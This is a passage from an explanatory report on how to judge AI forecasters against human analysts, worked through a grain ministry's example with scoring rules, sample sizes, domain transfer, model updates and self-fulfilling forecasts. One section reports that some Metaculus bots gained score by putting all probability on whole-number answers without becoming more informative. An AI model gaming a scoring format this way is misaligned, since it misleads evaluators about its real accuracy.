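Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the shortfall is at most z, y is the actual shortfall, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The ministry chooses the weights w(z) in advance, for example 1 for every amount above two million tonnes and 0 for the rest.

Quarters without a huge shortfall still count, so a forecaster who keeps predicting one gets a worse score each time none occurs. The score is proper because its weights depend on the threshold, not on the outcome. Multiplying an ordinary score by a weight that depends on the outcome would make it improper, because forecasters could improve their expected score by exaggerating the chance of the heavily weighted outcomes.

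Lerch and colleagues scored their simulated forecasters both ways, along with a third who always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes. Lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | All thresholds | Only thresholds in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the correct average | 0.46 | 0.018 |
| Always gives the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.575 |

The weighted score puts the extremist last by a wide margin. But the gap between the two sensible forecasters shrinks from 19 per cent to about 5 per cent, because extreme outcomes are rare and both forecasters usually give them low probabilities.

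Weighting does not reduce the number of questions needed and may increase it. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with one that had the wrong shape, using samples large enough to contain an average of five outcomes beyond the threshold. Such a sample needs 100 observations if 5 per cent of outcomes are beyond the threshold, and 5,000 if 0.1 per cent are. The weighted scores generally had no more statistical power than the unweighted ones, and at the most extreme thresholds the unweighted log score had much more.

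This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test of which one it is uses the probabilities that both gave to every outcome, as does the difference in log scores, so ignoring the ordinary outcomes discards evidence. Real forecasters are never exactly right, though, and one who is better overall can be worse on extremes. The ministry should therefore use a weighted score when it cares about extremes, and accept that the test may take longer.

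Single-number forecasts, such as an expected shortfall, need a different method. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) proposes one that uses scoring functions suited to the quantity the forecaster must report, such as a mean or a median.

### Substitutes for missing outcomes

If disasters are too rare to score, the ministry can look for indirect evidence, such as forecasts of precursors. A supplier may introduce export licences or taxes before it bans exports, and these measures are more common than bans. Suppose a precursor has a 2 per cent chance of happening and 5 per cent of precursors lead to disaster, so the disaster has a 0.1 per cent chance. Testing whether a forecaster knows the precursor's chance is 2 per cent rather than 6 takes about 380 questions, instead of the 7,800 needed to test forecasts of the disaster itself.

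However, the forecaster also has to estimate how often precursors lead to disaster. Distinguishing a rate of 5 per cent from one of 15 per cent takes about 150 precursors, which requires about 7,450 questions if each has a 2 per cent chance of producing a precursor. Using precursors therefore does little to reduce the number of questions needed to test this estimate, unless the ministry can collect precursors from other countries or from history. They also provide no test for disasters that arrive without warning.

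Waymo's crash figures show that minor failures can be an uncertain guide to major ones. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These figures make a lower death rate likely. But the reduction in injury crashes was 96 per cent for collisions between vehicles at intersections and 48 per cent for front-to-rear collisions. The reduction in deaths depends on which kinds of crash kill people, so it could be larger or smaller than either overall figure.

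The ministry can check the AI's forecasts for consistency without waiting for outcomes. If the AI gives each of ten suppliers a 0.1 per cent chance of banning exports, it contradicts itself if it also gives a 5 per cent chance that at least one of them will, because the ten chances add up to only 1 per cent. The ministry can run thousands of such checks in a day, and every contradiction reveals an error. Passing them is weak evidence of accuracy, since an AI that understates every risk tenfold can still be consistent.

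The ministry can simulate as many disasters as it needs. ForecastBench-Sim ran each of its simulated worlds about 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate the probabilities of ordinary events. An event with a 0.1 per cent chance would happen about once in those runs, and the standard error of its estimated probability would be as large as the probability itself. With 100,000 runs, the standard error would be a tenth of the probability.

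A good score in a simulation shows that the AI can estimate small probabilities in a world that follows the simulation's rules, but not that it can anticipate a disaster whose cause the designers left out. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 2011 that faster computers allow much more simulated testing of software, but the results are only as trustworthy as the test set-up and the program that decides which answers are correct.

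Officials can also examine the AI's reasoning. They might find that it estimated the chance of a joint export ban by multiplying together the chances of each supplier banning exports, as if one drought could not affect them all. That would be a good reason to distrust the forecast, even with no outcomes to score. But plausible reasoning cannot show whether 0.1 or 0.3 per cent is right, and an AI's written explanation may not describe how it reached the number.

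A method that has worked before deserves some trust, but not much if it has been tested in only a few cases. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no view and sees a method succeed n times out of n should put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If reviewers found the AI's reasoning sound in all eight past crises they examined, they should put the probability that it will be sound in the next one at 90 per cent.

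### Human judgement is also unproven

All these limits apply to people as well. If the ministry's analysts have called a joint export ban very unlikely in each of the past 40 quarters and none has happened, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5 per cent on the chance of a ban per quarter. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on ordinary questions, which are as poor a test of their skill with disasters as of an AI's. The ministry may reject the AI because nobody has shown that it can forecast disasters, but it has no better evidence that its analysts can.

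Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that because human surgeons make many errors, even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. Waiting for proof can also do harm. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that putting imperfect cars on the road might help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, although a public backlash against early crashes could stop the industry.

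The comparison with driving is limited because human driving has a long record. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so their death rate is known fairly precisely, though Kalra and Paddock warn that it changes over time. Records of less serious crashes are poorer. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. The ministry has no reliable error rate for forecasts of rare disasters, either for people or for the AI.

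The indirect evidence could favour either the AI or human judgment. The AI can answer thousands of consistency checks and simulated questions, while an analyst who spent 20 minutes on each of 7,800 questions would need 2,600 hours. But if many governments rely on the same AI, one mistake could leave all of them unprepared.

The ministry may not have to choose between its analysts and the AI. It could review its stocks whenever either warns of a disaster, though this would also mean more false alarms. If each misses one disaster in ten and their misses are independent, they will both miss only one in 100. The real figure is probably higher. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written versions of the same program fail together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Some disasters are probably hard for every forecaster too,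 and if the analysts and the AI miss exactly the same ones, using both adds no protection.

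## Whether an advantage carries over to other domains

A test score is an average over the questions in the test, so it measures how well the AI forecasts that mix. The Forecasting Research Institute's parity claim, for instance, is based on a benchmark that gives equal weight to market questions and questions from data series. The grain ministry asks about export bans, ports and harvests, so it needs to know how much of a lead on a different mix would remain on its own questions.

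### Re-weighting to the ministry's questions

If the test includes every kind of question that the ministry asks, the ministry can correct for the different proportions. It calculates the AI's average advantage on each kind (the humans' Brier score minus the AI's, so a positive number favours the AI). It then averages these advantages using the shares in its own workload. Suppose a test has 300 questions:

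| Kind of question | Share of the test | Share of the ministry's questions | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General news | 60% | 10% | +0.02 |
| Economics | 30% | 30% | +0.01 |
| Food trade | 10% | 60% | −0.02 |

The AI leads by 0.013 on the test's mix and trails by 0.007 on the ministry's.

The corrected figure is less precise because it depends heavily on only 30 food-trade questions. If a category makes up a share p of the test's n questions, the variance of its average is proportional to 1/(np). The ministry multiplies that average by w, the category's share of its own questions, which multiplies the variance by w². If questions in every category are equally noisy, adding up the categories gives

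effective sample size = n / Σ(w²/p)

The sum here is 0.01/0.6 + 0.09/0.3 + 0.36/0.1, or about 3.9, so the 300 questions count as about 77. If the two mixes were identical, the sum would be 1 and all 300 questions would count in full. If the ministry asked only about food trade, the 300 questions would count as 30.

Suppose the difference in score on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. The AI's lead of 0.013 on the test's mix has a standard error of about 0.006, so it is statistically significant. Its shortfall of 0.007 on the ministry's mix has a standard error of about 0.011, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.029 worse to 0.015 better. The ministry therefore cannot tell whether the AI or the humans forecast better on its mix.

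Re-weighting also corrects only for the categories that someone thought to record. Export bans and port tonnages are both food-trade questions, but an AI may be good at one and poor at the other. Finer categories soon have too few questions. Six topics, three question formats and three time horizons make 54 combinations, so 300 questions would average fewer than six per combination. If the test has no questions in a category, p is zero and the formula can't be used. The ministry then has to assume something about how an AI's advantage in one domain relates to its advantage in another.

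### A model of the spread between domains

A hierarchical model states that assumption explicitly. Each domain, meaning a subject area or a type of question, has its own true advantage, and these are spread around an overall mean μ with a standard deviation of τ. A test with m questions in a domain measures that domain's advantage with some error:

true advantage in a domain ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

measured advantage ~ Normal(true advantage, σ²/m)

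Here σ is the standard deviation of the score difference on one question.

Suppose a large study estimates the mean advantage at 0.010, with a standard error of 0.003, and the spread between domains at 0.012. The 95 per cent interval for the mean runs from 0.004 to 0.016, so the AI is clearly better on average. To predict its advantage in a new domain, the ministry has to combine the spread with the uncertainty about the mean:

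√(0.012² + 0.003²) ≈ 0.0124

An advantage of zero is 0.81 of these standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, 21 per cent of values fall below that point, so the AI would be worse than the humans in about one new domain in five. The 95 per cent interval for its advantage in a new domain is −0.014 to 0.034.

A bigger study of the same domains would barely reduce this risk. Even if the researchers knew that the mean advantage was exactly 0.010, the AI would still be worse in 20 per cent of new domains. But the ministry might accept a shortfall of up to 0.010, and the risk of a larger one is only about 5 per cent.

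In the model, if σ is 0.1, the public record carries as much weight as about 65 of the ministry's own questions, because the average of 65 questions has the same standard error, 0.0124. If the AI then trails by 0.010 on 100 of the ministry's questions, combining that result with the public record gives an estimated shortfall of 0.002 and a 39 per cent chance that the AI is truly better on the ministry's questions.

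### More domains or more questions

A study with J domains and m questions in each estimates the mean advantage with a standard error of

√(τ²/J + σ²/(Jm))

Adding questions to the same domains reduces only the second term, while adding domains reduces both. With τ at 0.012 and σ at 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Domains | Questions in each | Total questions | Standard error of the mean |
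|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 300 | 0.0079 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.0062 |
| 5 | 600 | 3,000 | 0.0057 |
| 50 | 60 | 3,000 | 0.0025 |

Spreading 300 questions over 30 domains is nearly as good as asking 3,000 questions in five. A standard error of 0.003, as in the example, requires more than 16 domains however many questions each contains, because 0.012/√16 is 0.003. A study of five domains can report a smaller standard error than this formula gives if it counts only chance variation in the outcomes, but that standard error applies only to those five domains.

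Researchers also need many domains to estimate the spread. If they measured five domains perfectly and found a spread of 0.012, the true spread could plausibly be from 0.007 to 0.034. The chance that the AI is worse in a new domain would then be from 8 to 39 per cent. With 30 domains, that range would narrow to 15 to 27 per cent.

All these figures depend on treating the ministry's domain as a random draw from the same population as the tested domains. Benchmark designers tend to choose subjects with plenty of news coverage and quick, public outcomes. An obscure export-licensing regime has neither, so the AI's advantage there could be further from the mean than the model predicts.

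### Results by question type

Metaculus's Spring 2026 tournament gives one indication of how much the gap between AI and humans varies. The question types ranked differently in the results that Metaculus had reported a year earlier:

| Question type | Bots' score, Q2 2025 | Bots' score, Spring 2026 | Questions, Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
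| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 |

The numeric figure covers only questions with a continuous range of answers, and Metaculus gave no confidence interval for it because the sample was so small. Even if the true gap were the same for all three types, differences as large as those in Spring would arise about a third of the time, assuming scores on each type varied as much as they did overall. The bots also did worst on multiple-choice questions in Q1 2025. If the order were random, the same type would come last in all three seasons one time in nine, so this is only weak evidence that the bots are worse at multiple-choice questions.

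Part of an advantage on numeric questions can come from the answer format. Bots submit a full probability curve through software, while people draw theirs by clicking on a screen. Some bot makers noticed that certain questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, could only have whole-number answers. Their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making their forecasts more informative. When Metaculus finds such questions, it converts them to a format that removes the benefit. A ministry that asks for tonnages should check that its scoring does not reward the same trick.

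### Results by subject

Studies of market questions find that an AI's accuracy varies widely by subject, but they don't measure its advantage over people. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) tested four models without search tools on 150 questions, 25 from each of six subjects. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sports, the latter worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50 per cent.

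An AI's poor score on sports does not show that people would do better. Baseball games are so unpredictable that even the closing odds in Choe and Ramdas's comparison scored only about 0.24, so an AI with the same score on those games would be as good as the bookmakers. Similarly, a good score on geopolitics may mean only that most of the questions were easy.

Some of the differences between models and subject areas in this study may also come from how the researchers recorded the forecasts. GPT-4.1 answered 88 per cent of the geopolitics questions correctly, but its Brier score was 0.40. Its score could not have been above 0.34 if it had given each of its answers a probability of at least 50 per cent. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence, and the model may have reported its confidence in "no" where the scoring expected the probability of "yes".

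Karkar and Chopra then gave the models up to ten news excerpts per question. GPT-5's score improved from 0.28 to 0.23 on sports but worsened from 0.24 to 0.27 on entertainment. Search can fail in a specialised field when an abbreviation has another meaning. One model correctly predicted that applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, but changed its answer to no after reading news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The ministry's questions are full of abbreviations that have more popular meanings elsewhere.

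*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* has larger samples, with about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025. It tested six models, also without search tools, and their best and worst subjects differed. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on geopolitics, scoring 0.102, while the newer Opus 4.6 did worst on the same 34 questions, scoring 0.229. Across all subjects, their scores differed by only 0.009.

The study includes no human forecasts, but the gap between two of its models varied by domain. Opus 4.1 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.003 overall. It led by 0.045 on geopolitics and 0.019 on science and technology, but trailed by 0.010 on sports. Some of that variation is luck, especially on geopolitics. Even so, a buyer with mostly sports questions would have had no good reason to choose Opus 4.1.

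### Ranking start-ups

AI has a much larger lead over people in one business test. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people which of 30 technology projects then raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, would raise the most. The models and people made all their forecasts over three days in the autumn of 2025, before anyone knew the results, and read the same anonymous 500-word summaries. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The 346 managers each made three of these comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

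| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Share of the top five's funds captured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 85% |
| Random choice | 0 | 19% |

The right-hand column shows how much money a forecaster's top five picks raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. The managers ranked the whole field poorly but were good at spotting the few big successes. Someone backing five projects would have done better following the managers than the best investor, even though the investor's overall ranking was more accurate.

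There is strong evidence that AI beat the managers' ranking (p = 0.001) but weaker evidence that it beat the best investor (p = 0.063). Gemini was the best of about 20 models, so some of its lead is probably luck. The models that did well in the first sample mostly did well again in a second sample of 26 projects, which no humans ranked, though the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.54.

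The 870 comparisons come from one website and one kind of product, so the hierarchical model should treat them as a single domain. The humans also worked without the searches and conversations that investors normally rely on. Csaszar and colleagues do not assume that their result generalises, and they suggest that it applies best to early screening from standard documents, where the outcome depends on outside buyers. They note that their task leaves out longer time horizons and competitors' reactions. Reactions do matter when forecasting export bans, because a supplier deciding whether to impose one responds to what other governments do. In the Financial Times test of Federal Reserve decisions, the AI only matched the market.

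Models' scores on other tests were poor predictors of their forecasting accuracy. The Claude models ranked near the bottom among AI forecasters despite strong scores on common benchmarks. Among 19 models, scores on a very hard academic exam explained about a third of the variation in forecasting accuracy, and scores on a coding test explained 9 per cent. If performance on other tasks is this weakly related to forecasting accuracy, a vendor's general benchmark results are little reason to trust its model's forecasts.

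Combining people with AI did not help here either. Merging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered its correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Averaging works best when the forecasters are similarly good and make different errors, so the domain also affects whether the ministry should combine its analysts' forecasts with the AI's.

### Conditional and causal questions

Current AI systems may have a smaller advantage, or none, on conditional questions, such as how likely a price is to jump if a supplier bans exports. Models did worse on such questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test and seemed not to fully understand the concept. Experts told Alexander they expected AI to improve gradually rather than suddenly. They thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute is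 working on a new experiment to measure this. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

Conditional forecasts also take longer to test, because they can be scored only if their conditions are met. If each condition has a 20 per cent chance of being met, the ministry has to ask 3,300 questions to get 660 it can score.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a ministry about the effects of its own decisions. Suppose supplies are tight in one quarter out of five. The ministry buys emergency grain in 80 per cent of tight quarters and 10 per cent of the others. Prices jump in 60 per cent of tight quarters and 10 per cent of the others, whether or not the ministry buys. Prices will then jump in 43 per cent of the quarters in which it buys and 13 per cent of those in which it does not. An AI that reported those two numbers would be accurate, but an official might wrongly conclude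 from them that buying causes price jumps.

FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, tells users in its guide *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* to switch to a separate tool when they control the condition, because that makes the question causal. Another approach is to add background conditions to the forecast. In the example, the ministry could ask for the chance of a price jump in tight quarters with and without a purchase, and the AI should give 60 per cent for both. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. According to Alexander, at least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on someone including the conditions that matter.

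Nobody can observe what would have happened if the ministry had decided differently, so real outcomes cannot directly settle a causal forecast about one decision. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times. They can then compare the AI's forecast with the decision's true effect in the game. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to predict than the game, but he argues that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions may be similar in both. Nobody has tested this assumption, though it is weaker than assuming equal accuracy. An AI can also learn the game's fixed rules, whereas the ministry has to guess how foreign governments make decisions.

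### Forecasts of AI progress

An AI can match the best humans in a domain where both forecast badly. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, that year. AI seems to have solved one in September. If the solution holds up, a 5 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, but a human and an AI who both gave that forecast get the same score.

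One such miss is weak evidence, since events given a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20. But other forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a survey from December 2024 in which the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, and the companies passed 100 billion by July.

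Experts who looked further ahead were less pessimistic, but their forecasts still implied a low chance in any one year. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that works out to about 6 per cent a year over 15 years.

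Some other forecasts of AI progress were accurate or too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the median forecast of the best score by the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. For a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Yet Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the forecasters on his panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would reach only 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 by September. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75.

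The misses are correlated, because anyone who underestimated the overall pace would have made forecasts that were too low for mathematics, revenue and most benchmarks at once. They may amount to only a few separate errors, which is one reason to be cautious about calling AI progress a permanent exception. Some of the experts Alexander consulted do not think there is a problem to explain.

One plausible reason an advantage doesn't carry over is that it depends on a habit suited to the original domain. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice suited its Spring tournament, where 67 per cent of yes-or-no questions resolved "no". In a field that changes quickly, the same advice makes the forecast probability of change too low. A forecaster with this habit will do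 well on a test of mostly slow-moving subjects, and the results won't show where the habit fails.

### Statistical against clinical prediction

The longest record of a forecasting advantage that carried over between domains comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple formulas with the judgement of clinicians and other professionals in predicting outcomes such as students' grades, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

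*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared formulas with professionals' judgment. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the professionals did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equal. The formulas' advantage did not depend much on the task or on the professionals' experience, but it was larger when the professionals had interviewed the people they were assessing.

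Because the 136 studies cover different tasks, they show how often an advantage on one task fails to carry over to another, which is the kind of evidence needed for the hierarchical model. No comparison of AI with human forecasters covers nearly as many domains.

In most of the exceptions, the professionals had information that the formula lacked. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula may give a 90 per cent chance that he will go tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that estimate. A modern AI forecaster could do better than a formula in such cases because it can read about the broken leg.

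However, researchers usually built each formula from past outcomes in the field where they tested it, which weakens the analogy to an AI forecaster. A formula for parole, for example, was fitted to parole records. The studies therefore show that the method works in many fields, but not that a formula built for one field works in another. An AI that has forecast well on news and market questions has no comparable grounding in grain exports unless someone has trained or tested it on them.

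An AI also works more like a clinician than a formula, because it reads a mixture of documents and weighs them without fixed rules. Csaszar and colleagues argue that AI should share one of the formulas' main strengths, which is being more consistent than people, who often give different answers to the same question on different days. But consistency removes only random error, so a consistent AI could still underestimate export bans every time. The human opponents were also weaker, since most of the studies tested individual professionals, whereas the ministry's analysts work as a team.

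Given this record, the ministry could easily add a simple formula to its test. Officials would fit the formula to past export restrictions, using prices, stocks and harvest estimates, and score it on the same questions as the analysts and the AI. If the formula does as well as the AI on export bans, the ministry can use it for those questions and keep the AI for questions that have no past records to fit a formula to.

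## Changes in the AI and the world after deployment

Suppose the AI wins the grain ministry's trial, and the ministry starts using the AI's forecasts to trigger purchases. The track record that justified the switch covers one version of the AI, one period and one team of analysts in regular practice, all of which can change. The vendor may update the model or its search tools. The world may change in ways that make past performance a poor guide, which statisticians call distribution shift. The ministry's purchases may alter the events that the AI forecasts. The analysts may lose practice or leave, so that the ministry has nobody to compare the AI with.

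### Evidence about an older version

Hospitals have more experience than forecasters do with AI models that change after deployment. Epic Systems, an American hospital software company, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2022 it released a second version, which uses a different kind of model and lets each hospital tune it to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It reported each version's AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The old version's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84 depending on the site, and the new version's was between 0.82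 and 0.92.

Anyone who judged the new version by the old one's record would have underestimated it at every site. Updates can also make a forecaster worse at what a particular user needs, as the geopolitics scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 suggest.

An old record still tells the ministry something about the new version, and it can work out how much. Suppose the AI's advantage changes from one version to the next by an amount with a standard deviation of ω, and the score difference on one question has a standard deviation of σ. Then n questions answered by the old version count, as evidence about the new one, as

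n / (1 + nω²/σ²)

The old version's average advantage has a variance of σ²/n, and the update adds ω². The formula gives the number of fresh questions that would leave the same total uncertainty. With σ at 0.09, a record of 660 questions shrinks as follows:

| Typical change per update (Brier score) | Worth after one update | Worth after two updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 217 questions | 130 questions |
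| 0.01 | 72 questions | 38 questions |
| 0.02 | 20 questions | 10 questions |

A longer record from before an update adds little. If updates typically change the AI's advantage by ω = 0.01, even a million old questions count as no more than 81 new ones, because σ²/ω² is 81. The ministry can estimate ω by running the old and new versions on the same questions, which analysts don't need to answer. It should not test the new version on the original 660 questions, because the model may have learned their outcomes in training.

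For gradual changes, the ministry can instead give each result a weight that halves at fixed intervals. If 20 questions resolve each month, a half-life of one year eventually makes the average as precise as an unweighted average of about 690 questions. A half-life of three months reacts faster to change, but the average is then only as precise as an unweighted average of about 170.

### Questions that outlast the model

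If the vendor replaces its model every six months and the ministry asks 20 questions a month that each take three months to resolve, only the 60 questions from the first three months resolve before the model is replaced. If each question took a year to resolve, the ministry would have no results by then.

A user could ask the vendor to keep the old version running, but a frozen model gets out of date. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested language models on questions generated from daily news and found that their accuracy fell significantly between January 2020 and December 2024. The decline was smooth and larger than the researchers had expected. Those models are old, and search tools should help current systems keep up, but a model's background knowledge still becomes outdated.

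The ministry could get results sooner by asking short-term questions, such as whether a supplier will introduce export licences within two weeks. But an AI that interprets this week's news well may be bad at forecasting next year's harvest, so the ministry would be replacing one uncertain inference with another.

The ministry could also judge the vendor's record across versions. If five versions in a row have beaten the analysts, Littlewood and Strigini's rule for someone with no prior view gives the next version a 6 in 7 chance of beating them too. This is useful evidence, but it requires five completed trials.

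### Epic's developer figures

The first version of Epic's sepsis model did far worse in an outside test than Epic had reported, although the gap could be explained without any of these changes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 per cent), even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospitalisations.

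The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, when a warning comes too late to help. An AI forecaster would similarly get credit it hadn't earned if its vendor tested it on export bans that the analysts had already warned about in a report the forecaster could read.

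The COVID-19 pandemic later changed the conditions in which the model was used. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 per cent three weeks before a hospital system's first COVID-19 case to 21 per cent three weeks after it. Part of the rise came from cancelled operations, which left a sicker group of patients in hospital. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43 per cent, even though the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so the model may have been as accurate as before, but the hospital could no longer use it in the same way.

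### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness from what people typed into Google. It was faster than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which arrive one to two weeks late. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared its estimates with the official figures over ten flu seasons. They report R², the share of the weekly variation in the official figures that the estimates explain:

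| Version | R² in the period used to build it | R² in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2008) | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Updated (2009) | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The original version of Google Flu Trends picked up only 3 per cent of the extra doctor visits during the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Google then updated it, and in the winter of 2012–13 the new version estimated that visits for flu-like illness peaked at 10.6 per cent of all doctor visits, when the official figure was 6.1 per cent. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

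The 2009 failure came from a change in the world that exposed a weakness in the method. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, Google had chosen its search terms from 50 million candidates to fit 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by luck. Many rose and fell with the seasons, and Google had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. The resulting model was "part flu detector, part winter detector", so it failed when the 2009 pandemic began in spring.

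The later overestimates probably came mostly from changes to Google's search engine. *The Parable of Google Flu* points out that Google began suggesting related searches in 2011 and showing possible diagnoses for symptoms in 2012. Both could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Press coverage may have contributed in 2012–13, but the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, which is too long for one winter's news to explain. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published its search terms. Olson and colleagues also suggest that epidemics affected different age groups and places than they had in the period used to build the model.

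A ministry could make the same mistake without changing its AI, if the search engine the AI relies on changed how it ranks results.

Judging Google Flu Trends by R² alone could have hidden the problem. Its weekly R² in 2012–13 was 0.90 because its estimates rose and fell with the official figures, even though they were far too high. A simple projection from old CDC data had an average error of 0.31, against 0.49 for Google Flu Trends, and combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. Google's estimates were therefore still useful, but only to someone who kept collecting the slower official data.

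### Forecasts that change the outcome

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the thing it predicts. The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction* traces the idea to 1950s work by the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift that results from using the model.

Suppose the ministry buys so much that its emergency purchases raise world prices, which makes suppliers more likely to ban exports to protect their own consumers. The chance of a ban is 20 per cent if the ministry does not buy and 45 per cent if it does. Under its 30 per cent rule, a forecast of 20 per cent leads to no purchase and a forecast of 45 per cent leads to a purchase, so either forecast would be correct. A forecaster that gave 20 per cent and one that gave 45 per cent would both be perfectly calibrated, but the second would cause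 more bans by prompting the ministry to buy.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence events, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give a medical example. A patient has a 50 per cent risk without treatment and a 10 per cent risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk. A prediction of 30 per cent could lead to partial treatment that leaves the risk at 30 per cent, making the prediction accurate but the patient worse off than with full treatment.

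A model can score well after deployment even while its use harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients predicted to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so those patients now die even sooner, which makes the model better at telling them apart from patients with slower-growing tumours.

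They also prove, for a simplified case, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it cannot have changed any outcomes. The result applies to decisions meant to change the predicted event. A rain forecast can stay calibrated and still be useful, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains.

### Warnings that people act on

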